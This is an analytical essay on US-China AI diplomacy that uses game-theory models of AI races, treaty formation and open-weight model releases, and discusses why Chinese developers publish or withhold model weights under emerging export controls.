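Declarations can be useful even if they don't control anyone. The best example so far is the incident channel, which people have compared to the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. The hotline gave each government a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, even though it didn't reduce the number of warheads.

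Released models may make such a channel more valuable. Suppose a criminal gang uses a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals. Investigators might recognise the model and suspect the Chinese government, although anyone could have downloaded it. A quick message from Beijing could include evidence and an offer to help find the gang, though it would not prove Beijing's innocence. Bessent has said he wants the two countries to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attackers who don't work for any state. The channel could help even if neither government controls the released models.

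Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees a similar benefit in the September summit as a whole. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he hopes that crisis procedures and regular contact between officials can make relations stable whether or not the two leaders get along. A channel with no staff would not provide that stability.

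Agreed definitions and tests would matter even more for a later binding agreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much further behind the best American models on CAISI's tests than on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. If a treaty banned the publication of models above a certain level of ability, the United States and China could disagree about whether the same model was legal. They could agree on the tests beforehand without either giving anything up. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, would be a first step.

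Talks may become a substitute for action. A government can announce a dialogue, take credit for it and put off harder decisions for years. McBride and Thierer worry instead that international agreements give authoritarian governments an opportunity to weaken international norms. They still call dialogue on AI safety "wise", but they oppose binding limits and think the United States should go no further than talking.

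Abiri welcomes the incident channel as a good first step, but points out that it is used only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such rules could cover models that nobody has copied yet. Abiri thinks American policy is an obstacle, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest he is right.

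## Why might states that all prefer restraint still race?

Two governments can both want AI development to slow down and still speed it up. Each may expect to gain by racing, whatever the other does, or each may be willing to hold back but suspect that the other won't. A declaration can reduce that suspicion, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to race in the first case.

### The prisoner's dilemma

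In a simple game, two rival states, North and South, must each decide whether to restrain their AI development, for example by capping the compute for new models, or to race. A state that races alone gains a lead and gets 5. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, neither gains a lead and both take more risks, so each gets 1. A state that restrains alone gets 0. These numbers and the thresholds calculated from them below are only illustrations. The table lists North's payoff first.

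| | South restrains | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs T, the temptation to race alone (5); R, the reward for mutual restraint (3); P, the punishment when both race (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for restraining alone (0).

If North expects South to show restraint, it gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If North expects South to race, it gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. South faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give the same result.

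*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses security. The formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both states, because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a later one. Someone who expects a shared disaster soon would assign different payoffs.

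### The stag hunt

The game changes if T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. A state that races alone might still get ahead, but it is more likely to cause a disaster that it also suffers. If South restrains, North gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing. If South races, North still does better by racing, with 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

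North's best choice depends on how much it trusts South. Let q be North's estimate of the probability that South will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 3q ≥ q + 1, which means q ≥ 1/2. At 60%, North expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races even though it would prefer that both states hold back.

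Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI that it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, leading to a loss of control or Chinese domination, outcomes it considers equally bad, so it builds. If it were sure that China would hold back, waiting would carry no risk, so it would wait.

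The better mutual restraint is compared with a race, the less trust it requires. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. Under these payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, though this depends on a mutual race being as bad as they think.

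### Why a declaration helps in only one of the games

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't change the payoffs, and a declaration is close to that. Suppose South announces in the prisoner's dilemma that it will restrain. North races whether or not it believes South, expecting a payoff of 5 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. South also does better by racing, so it has no reason to keep its word.

In the stag hunt, the same announcement can change what both states do. If North believes South will restrain, it restrains too, because it gets 3 from restraining and only 2 from racing. South expects this and keeps its promise for the same reason. Neither state wants to break the declaration once each thinks the other is more than 50% likely to restrain. Ruth and Omar's Monday meeting was also a stag hunt, so they needed no fines.

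But even if South secretly intends to race, it wants North to restrain, because South then gets 2 instead of 1. A distrustful South might therefore make the same promise as a sincere one, and North can't tell from the promise which it is facing. Omar has no such motive to mislead Ruth, because if he is late he gets 2 whether or not she is on time. Cheap talk works best between states that already partly trust each other.

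Katzke and Futerman count a public statement as a weak commitment, because a state that breaks it loses credibility. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, that loss would have to be worth more than 2 to make racing alone less attractive than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at stronger signals, which affect what a state would later gain by using a decisive lead against its rival. Unlike public statements and these signals, verification leaves the payoffs unchanged and gives each state a reason to trust the other.

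### Which game are states playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for telling the two games apart. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important work. In the paper's model, the country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Each can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by cutting back on safety. If only one accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

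The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the average gain from accelerating, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by how much more coming first is worth than coming second. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. With a catastrophe cost (c) of 1, both countries accelerate. With a cost of 3, the race becomes a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely (1.8/3) to do the same.

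Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however large c is. Once one country has accelerated, both bear the full cost, so the other adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is questionable, because two reckless projects may well be more dangerous than one.

The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to become a stag hunt, setting the payoff to 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. The probability must exceed 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. One commenter points out that some leaders might value winning very highly, for instance because they hope that superintelligence will cure ageing.

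An agreement would be very fragile if the chance of catastrophe were just above the threshold. At 10%, racing alone and mutual restraint are equally good for a state, so it would have to be completely certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 20%, it would need to be only 44% confident, assuming, as the post does, that losing is as bad as winning is good.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between racing and pausing, where a state that pauses can still win, but more slowly and safely. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 9 times, the states are in a stag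 hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above about 9 times, each pauses even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Some governments may not want mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. On these payoffs alone, both players prefer a mutual race, which game theorists call a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk exceeds about 13%. A government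 that believes the risk is lower has no reason to sign an agreement, even if it trusts its rival to comply.

### Repeated play and slow discovery

States choose repeatedly, and they can watch each other and respond. The threat of a response can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose North and South play the game with T = 5 repeatedly, with no known last round, and each restrains until it discovers that the other has raced, then races in every round after that.

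The discount factor d is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period later. An impatient government has a low d. It is also lower if the game may end before the next period, since the payoff may then never arrive.

A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R + dR + d²R + …, or R/(1 − d). A state that breaks it gets T for the k periods until the other finds out, and P in every period after that. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth

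T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P·d^k/(1 − d).

Restraint is worth at least as much if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranged, the condition is

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other state discovers a breach after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes four periods, d must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. In both cases, a payoff received when the breach is discovered must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

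Suppose each period lasts three months, and a government values the next period at 95% of the present one and sees a 10% chance each period that the game will end, with no payoffs afterwards. Its d is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is just high enough to sustain an agreement if breaches take a year (four periods) to discover. If the chance of the game ending is 15%, d falls to about 0.81 and the agreement fails unless inspectors can find a breach within nine months.

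How quickly states can detect a violation depends on what the agreement forbids. If a company published a forbidden model, everyone could know within hours. Secret training could stay hidden for much longer, so an agreement on training needs either more patient governments or better inspection.

Permanent retaliation has its own drawbacks. A false alarm would end cooperation for good, and retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, which gets 1 instead of 3. A known end date is even worse for an agreement. Both states race in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since both expect that, they have no reason to show restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

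Abraham and colleagues consider AGI a special problem because its arrival ends the game. In their repeated version, countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress until one of them builds AGI. The threat of permanent retaliation deters cheating if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual racing. If AGI may be close, a cheater might win before retaliation takes effect. In the model, accelerating affects who builds AGI but not when. If racing also brings AGI closer, as most people would expect, there is even less time to retaliate.

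### How public weights change the payoffs

Open-weight models can make an agreement harder or easier to keep. While North and South hold back, people elsewhere can fine-tune published models, and companies outside the agreement may train better ones. The two states then give up some of their lead and get less safety in return. If this cuts R, the payoff from mutual restraint, from 3 to 2, the d required when cheating is discovered after one period rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the stag hunt, racing alone would then yield as much as mutual restraint, so a state would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

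But a state that breaks the agreement may not keep its gains for long, because others may distil its new model or one of its own companies may publish the weights. If this cuts T from 5 to 4 and R stays at 3, the required d falls to one third. Cheating becomes less attractive, even if the states are no more trustworthy than before.

| Case | T | R | P | Smallest d, discovery after 1 period | Smallest d, discovery after 4 periods |
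|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Outsiders make progress | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The cheater's gains leak | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

When both happen to the same extent, the agreement is harder to keep than with no spread. With R at 2, T would have to fall to 3 to bring the required d back to 0.5.

Roussel and colleagues' model also shows that leaks can stabilise a mutual pause, because spill-overs to the loser reduce the winner's advantage. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% of the winner's payoff instead of nothing, the lower of their two thresholds falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. A mutual pause can then be stable even if a catastrophe would be somewhat less bad than winning would be good. Spill-overs between rivals may be large. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), they account for 81% of the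 follower's progress at the start, though this figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement.

The spread of open-weight models could also make a mutual race less attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared risks such as proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. If racing companies keep publishing models that criminals then use against both states, the payoff from a mutual race, P, might fall from 1 to 0.5. With T = 5 and R = 3, the d required for cooperation would drop from 0.5 to about 0.44.

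How much each payoff changes depends on the kind of breach. A company that breaks an agreement to win customers has to let them use its model, and some of them may distil it. A state that wants a secret military lead would not publish its model or sell access to it, so its gains would leak mainly through spies and T would stay close to 5. Leaks therefore do the least to discourage this kind of breach, which is the most dangerous. R may not fall much either, because few outsiders can train a leading model.

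### Information and decisiveness

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other. In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

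Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins. For two teams and a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
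| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up. A strong team will do the same if it knows that its rival is close behind. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's can't tell whether cutting safety would make a difference, so they take fewer risks. Lower enmity makes the race safer in every case, and when enmity is 0.5, the race is safer if teams know both capabilities than if they know only their own.

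In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the contest. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Unless a race is highly decisive, it is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, but may give up most of their safety measures to win if they discover they are nearly level.

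They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, but by 1961 it had learned that it was ahead, with 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance can't have been the only reason for the race. They chose the case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test whether the model is right.

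Anyone can test open-weight models, so rivals can learn a lot about how capable each country's companies are, although the most advanced models inside those companies remain secret. In 2026, these tests put rivals only a few months apart. Many people who expect superintelligence believe a lead of a few months could decide everything. If they are right, knowing that the gap is so small may encourage both sides to cut safety. But if the benefits of AI spread slowly through the economy, a short lead is worth less and openness is mostly reassuring.

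A leader could also make restraint more attractive by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, meaning that both sides prefer to keep it even if no one forces them to. Amodei's proposal offered China few benefits of this kind.

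### Governments are not single players

All these models treat a state as one person with consistent aims, but a government contains many people who want different things. Roussel and colleagues describe "nested games" inside each country. An American president, for example, may sacrifice a long-term national interest to win the next election. In the repeated game, the president's d may be much lower than the country's. Companies also have their own aims. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports simulated races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states.

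Katzke and Futerman reply that the case for racing depends on the same simplification. A state has reason to race for superintelligence only if it understands what superintelligence could do and acts to protect itself. A state that understands this should also see the danger of losing control. If governments are too confused or divided for the argument for restraint to apply, the argument that they are bound to race also fails.

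This is a good answer to the claim that game theory makes a race inevitable, but it doesn't show that real governments will cooperate. They may understand the military value of AI and still disagree about its dangers. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' formula, one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose North rates the harm from a catastrophe at 3 and South rates it at 1. South accelerates whatever North does. North would have preferred mutual restraint, but it expects this and accelerates too.

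Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the safety institutes founded after the Bletchley summit. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of those letters and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their evidence shows that researchers and the public are worried, but it is weaker on the leaders who would have to sign an agreement. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but neither Trump nor China's ministries welcomed his call to slow down. The same post notes that Xi has given a speech mentioning the risk of losing control of AI. Officials may privately be more worried than they sound, since a government that wants concessions has a reason to look unconcerned.

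## What changes when many actors can build and publish models?

North and South each had to consider only the other. With more players, a state can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from the safety that its members make sacrifices to provide. A developer outside the agreement can also publish the kind of model that all the others are keeping closed.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

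No world authority can force a country to join a treaty, so countries need their own reasons to join. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many countries would join a treaty and stay in it.

Suppose ten countries can each restrain their AI development. A country that does so loses 2.5 but gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. (The numbers are illustrative, but the model is Barrett's.) Restraint therefore leaves a country 1.5 worse off, whatever the others do. In this ten-player prisoner's dilemma, no country shows restraint without a treaty and each gets 0, although each would get 7.5 if all ten did.

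A treaty changes this because its members decide together. They restrain themselves if that makes them better off as a group, which takes at least three of them:

| Countries showing restraint | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

Only a coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop and all ten countries would get 0. Members therefore prefer to stay. A fourth country would get 1.5 by joining but 3 by staying out, so it stays out. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is the cost of restraint and d is the benefit each member gets from one country's restraint. The ten countries together get 22.5 from the treaty, compared with 75 if all of them joined.

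All ten countries could try to do better by signing a treaty that ends if anyone leaves. But if one country left, the other nine would get 6.5 each by continuing the treaty and nothing by ending it, so they would continue. The country that left would get 9 instead of 7.5. Since every country can foresee this, the threat to end the treaty wouldn't deter any of them from leaving.

Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem. Permanent retaliation could sustain restraint between North and South, but Barrett points out that countries would rather renegotiate than punish themselves forever. He considers a milder punishment, in which a country that cheats in one round must restrain itself alone in the next, but the limit is again three countries. With three, the two punishers get 1 each in that round, more than the 0.5 they would get if all three resumed restraint, so they are willing to carry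 it out. With ten, the nine punishers would get 1 each instead of 7.5, so they would forgive the cheat immediately.

More countries join when there is less to gain from cooperating. If each country gave up 9.5 by showing restraint, instead of 2.5, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett gives an example in which a treaty can keep 150 countries as members because full cooperation leaves each only slightly better off.

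Better inspection would not make the coalition any larger. With these numbers, the limit on the coalition's size is the same in a version of Barrett's model where every country keeps all its promises. International law obliges countries to keep a treaty only if they choose to join it.

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, which makes it too pessimistic about AI agreements. Suppose that restraint by either the United States or China gives every country a benefit of 4, but the country restraining itself also loses 5. Under a pact between the two, each would gain 8 and lose 5, for a net gain of 3. Neither would leave, because the other would then abandon restraint too and both would lose that gain. The remaining countries would benefit without restraining themselves, but few of them can train a leading model, so their restraint would add little.

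### Trade penalties in the Montreal Protocol

Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This is partly because the payoffs were unusually good. According to Barrett, a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. But poorer countries needed a reason to join, and factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

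The treaty therefore restricts trade between members and non-members. In the ten-country example, an outsider always loses 1.5 by joining, before counting trade restrictions. Suppose each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3. With three members, the restrictions reduce it by only 0.9, so outsiders stay out. With six, the reduction is 1.8, so the next country joins, and each new member adds 0.3 to the loss for those still outside. Once all ten are in, a country that left would get 9 − 2.7, or 6.3, instead of 7.5.

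Such a treaty needs enough members at the start, so it could require ratification by six countries before taking effect. Its members must also be willing to accept their own losses from reduced trade. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, negotiated ten years after Montreal, had no comparable penalty for staying out.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that a US ban on publishing weights probably couldn't slow Chinese progress. Universities, start-ups and governments that cannot afford to build their own models would build on Chinese ones instead, much as factories move abroad when one country regulates them. This is a good argument against a ban by the US alone, but not against a restriction that both countries adopt.

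A trade penalty would work best against companies and states that want something from the members, such as chips or customers, and less well against a developer that gives its model away. Members could stop their own companies from using the model, but customs checks can't stop the file from crossing borders.

### When one release is enough

In Barrett's model, a tenth country that refuses to cooperate lowers the payoff of each of the others by only 1. Published weights can damage an agreement much more, by creating what economists call a weakest-link problem. If nine developers keep a dangerous model closed and the tenth publishes an equally capable one, the nine gain almost nothing from their restraint.

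Suppose each of ten developers gives up 2.5 by keeping its model closed, and each gets 10 if all ten do so but nothing if even one publishes. A developer then has no incentive to free-ride, because publishing while the others hold back would save it 2.5 but lose it 10. This is a stag hunt, in which universal restraint and universal publication are both equilibria. Universal publication is an equilibrium because a developer that expects someone else to publish has no reason to give up the 2.5.

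Ten developers need a lot of trust in one another to hold back. For each of them, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will do the same is at least 25%. If each of the nine is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is only 13%. To reach 25%, each would have to be about 86% likely to hold back. With three developers and the same payoffs, it would be enough for each of the other two to be 50% likely to hold back.

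Developers may also disagree about the danger. If one of them values universal restraint at only 2, it will publish regardless of what the others do, because it would give up 2.5 by holding back. Whether all ten hold back therefore depends on the least worried developer.

The all-or-nothing payoffs exaggerate the problem, because a release does less harm if it comes later or the model is weaker. If nine developers hold back for a year while the tenth catches up, defenders have that year to prepare.

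### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release can happen even if every developer wants to do the right thing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. Publishing could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Even if nearly all the scientists think publication is too dangerous, one who disagrees can publish anyway. The person who acts has the most favourable view of the consequences, and that view is often mistaken. In a bigger group, the most optimistic person is likely to be more badly mistaken.

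If ten developers can each train a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With three developers, the chance is 27%. To reduce it to 10% with ten developers, each would need to have only about a 1% chance of publishing.

If the 10% is a yearly chance, the first release comes on average after about a year and a half with ten developers and nearly four years with three.

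These calculations depend mainly on how many organisations can train a leading model, which the supply of chips limits. The millions of people who download models don't affect the calculations, because they can only copy and alter what someone has already published, unless they steal a closed model's weights.

In practice, developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Once one has published a model with a dangerous ability, the others do less additional harm by following. Shared test results could also make all of them more cautious. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that members of such a group should defer to the group's judgement, for example by voting. If publication required the support of at least six of the ten developers, each with the same 10% chance of being in favour, it would happen about once in 7,000 cases. But a vote could also block useful releases,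 and AI developers have nobody to organise one.

A government can reduce the number of independent decisions by requiring several developers to get its permission. Suppose seven of the ten developers needed permission from the same government, which had a 10% chance of giving it. There would then be four independent decisions instead of ten, and the probability of a release would fall from 65% to at most 34%. Most of the leading developers of open-weight models are under China's government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that it could stop them from publishing. But so far it has let them publish, and the developers have good reasons to continue.

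### Why developers that are behind publish

The company with the best model can charge a high price for it and would lose that income by publishing it. A company with the fifth-best model couldn't charge much anyway, so it loses little income by publishing and may become famous.

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said the success of DeepSeek-R1 changed the leadership's mind (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The company saw that it could become well known by publishing a model and still earn money from hosting it. Li also said American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service. With the weights, they can run the model on their own machines without sending data to China.

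Publishing a model doesn't always reduce its developer's sales. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot's income from its hosted service has reportedly tripled since the release of Kimi K3. The model is free to download, but running it takes 16 expensive chips, so many customers would rather pay Moonshot to run it for them. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business.

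Webster points out that Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve all their users while training their next models. When they publish the weights, some users can run the models on other people's chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States.

Free models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists an effort to undermine American companies' revenue as one of five explanations for China's strategy. It is hard to know how much of this pressure is deliberate, because a company that only wanted more users would also give its model away.

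A widely used model can bring the Chinese government influence. In June 2026, the G7 countries discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. At about the same time, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation, as Stan (2026) reports in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. Twenty-nine countries signed on as founding members in July. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because they can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Eight of them had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it came out, according to Sharma.

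Users value published weights because no foreign government can switch them off. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 made this advantage clear. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen. Lawfare sees both releases as responses to the US order. The order may have influenced their timing and advertising, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day or two.

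Open-weight models make a country only partly independent of its supplier. Sharma compares China's models to the network equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries on cheap state credit, which is hard to replace once a network depends on it. The United States is spending nearly $5 billion to replace Chinese equipment in its own rural networks and hasn't finished after six years. A country can keep a downloaded model forever, but it still needs someone to supply the next version. The hardware may also come from the same supplier. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that turned out to be DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. For now, Sharma thinks most users could still switch fairly easily.

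### Why some developers stop publishing

As a company catches up with its competitors, it gives up more income by publishing its best models, so it would be expected to stop. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. According to Chinese media reports cited by Cheung and Wang, its engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about income from the hosted service. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, when it launched the model in November 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba says that this model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed.

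Not every company that catches up will do the same. Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though the model was only about three months behind the best closed models. Moonshot has no cloud business as large as Alibaba's, so it may need the attention from publishing more. Stanford HAI is unsure whether any of the Chinese companies' ways of making money from open-weight models will last.

Security concerns could also lead the Chinese government to restrict open-weight models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would prompt this, although some people expect it to. The authorities already check the identity of people who go online and monitor what they post, so a dissident with a capable model would still struggle to reach a large audience unnoticed. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese targets a more plausible reason for a clampdown, though they had evidently not caused one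 by August 2026.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. This more reassuring argument may be right about hostile states, but a criminal gang doesn't need nearly that scale and could rent enough chips for a weekend.

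### Where Chinese policy is heading

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot put Kimi K3 online, Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open-weight models whatever the risks.

Webster disagrees. Openness was the first of four principles in the speech, and the second was to keep AI secure and controllable. Xi also called for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 Chinese government plan, written before modern language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

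Officials were considering limits before the speech. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring the models' public release.

On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. They would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, nor anything already public. These exemptions make sense because a company keeps control of a model it hosts, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. The draft targets unpublished models before they are deployed abroad,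 while the government can still stop them from leaving the country.

The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Its stated aims included preventing the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

People read these signs in opposite ways. Even before the draft, Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, thought China appeared to be choosing to guard its best technology instead of spreading it. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, described the draft controls as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. On this view, officials could still refuse a release even under simplified licensing.

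Others expect most models to stay open. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that China's government is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it could. Cheung and Wang, who wrote before the draft, expected a tiered system. Under one such proposal, by the legal scholar Chen Bing, developers would only have to register basic models. Leading models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that bear directly on national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

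The evidence since October slightly favours the expectation that most models will stay open. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the government was still consulting the public on its draft. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but this is weak evidence about government policy because the company had also kept Qwen 3 Max closed before the draft existed. A better test will come when a Chinese company wants to publish a clearly dangerous model, such as one as good at hacking as the best closed models of the time.

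A tiered system would give China the power to review models before release, which an international agreement on publication would require. China could adopt the system without trusting the United States, because it would be protecting its own networks and companies. But China might use the system only to keep valuable technology from foreigners, and relax it whenever influence abroad seemed more important.

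Even if China completely banned publishing model weights, developers elsewhere would still have the same reasons to publish. Some company will always be behind and tempted to give its model away. But the best open-weight models would probably be further behind the frontier for a while, since Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was much further behind at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

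## What happened to the US controls on cryptography exports in the 1990s?

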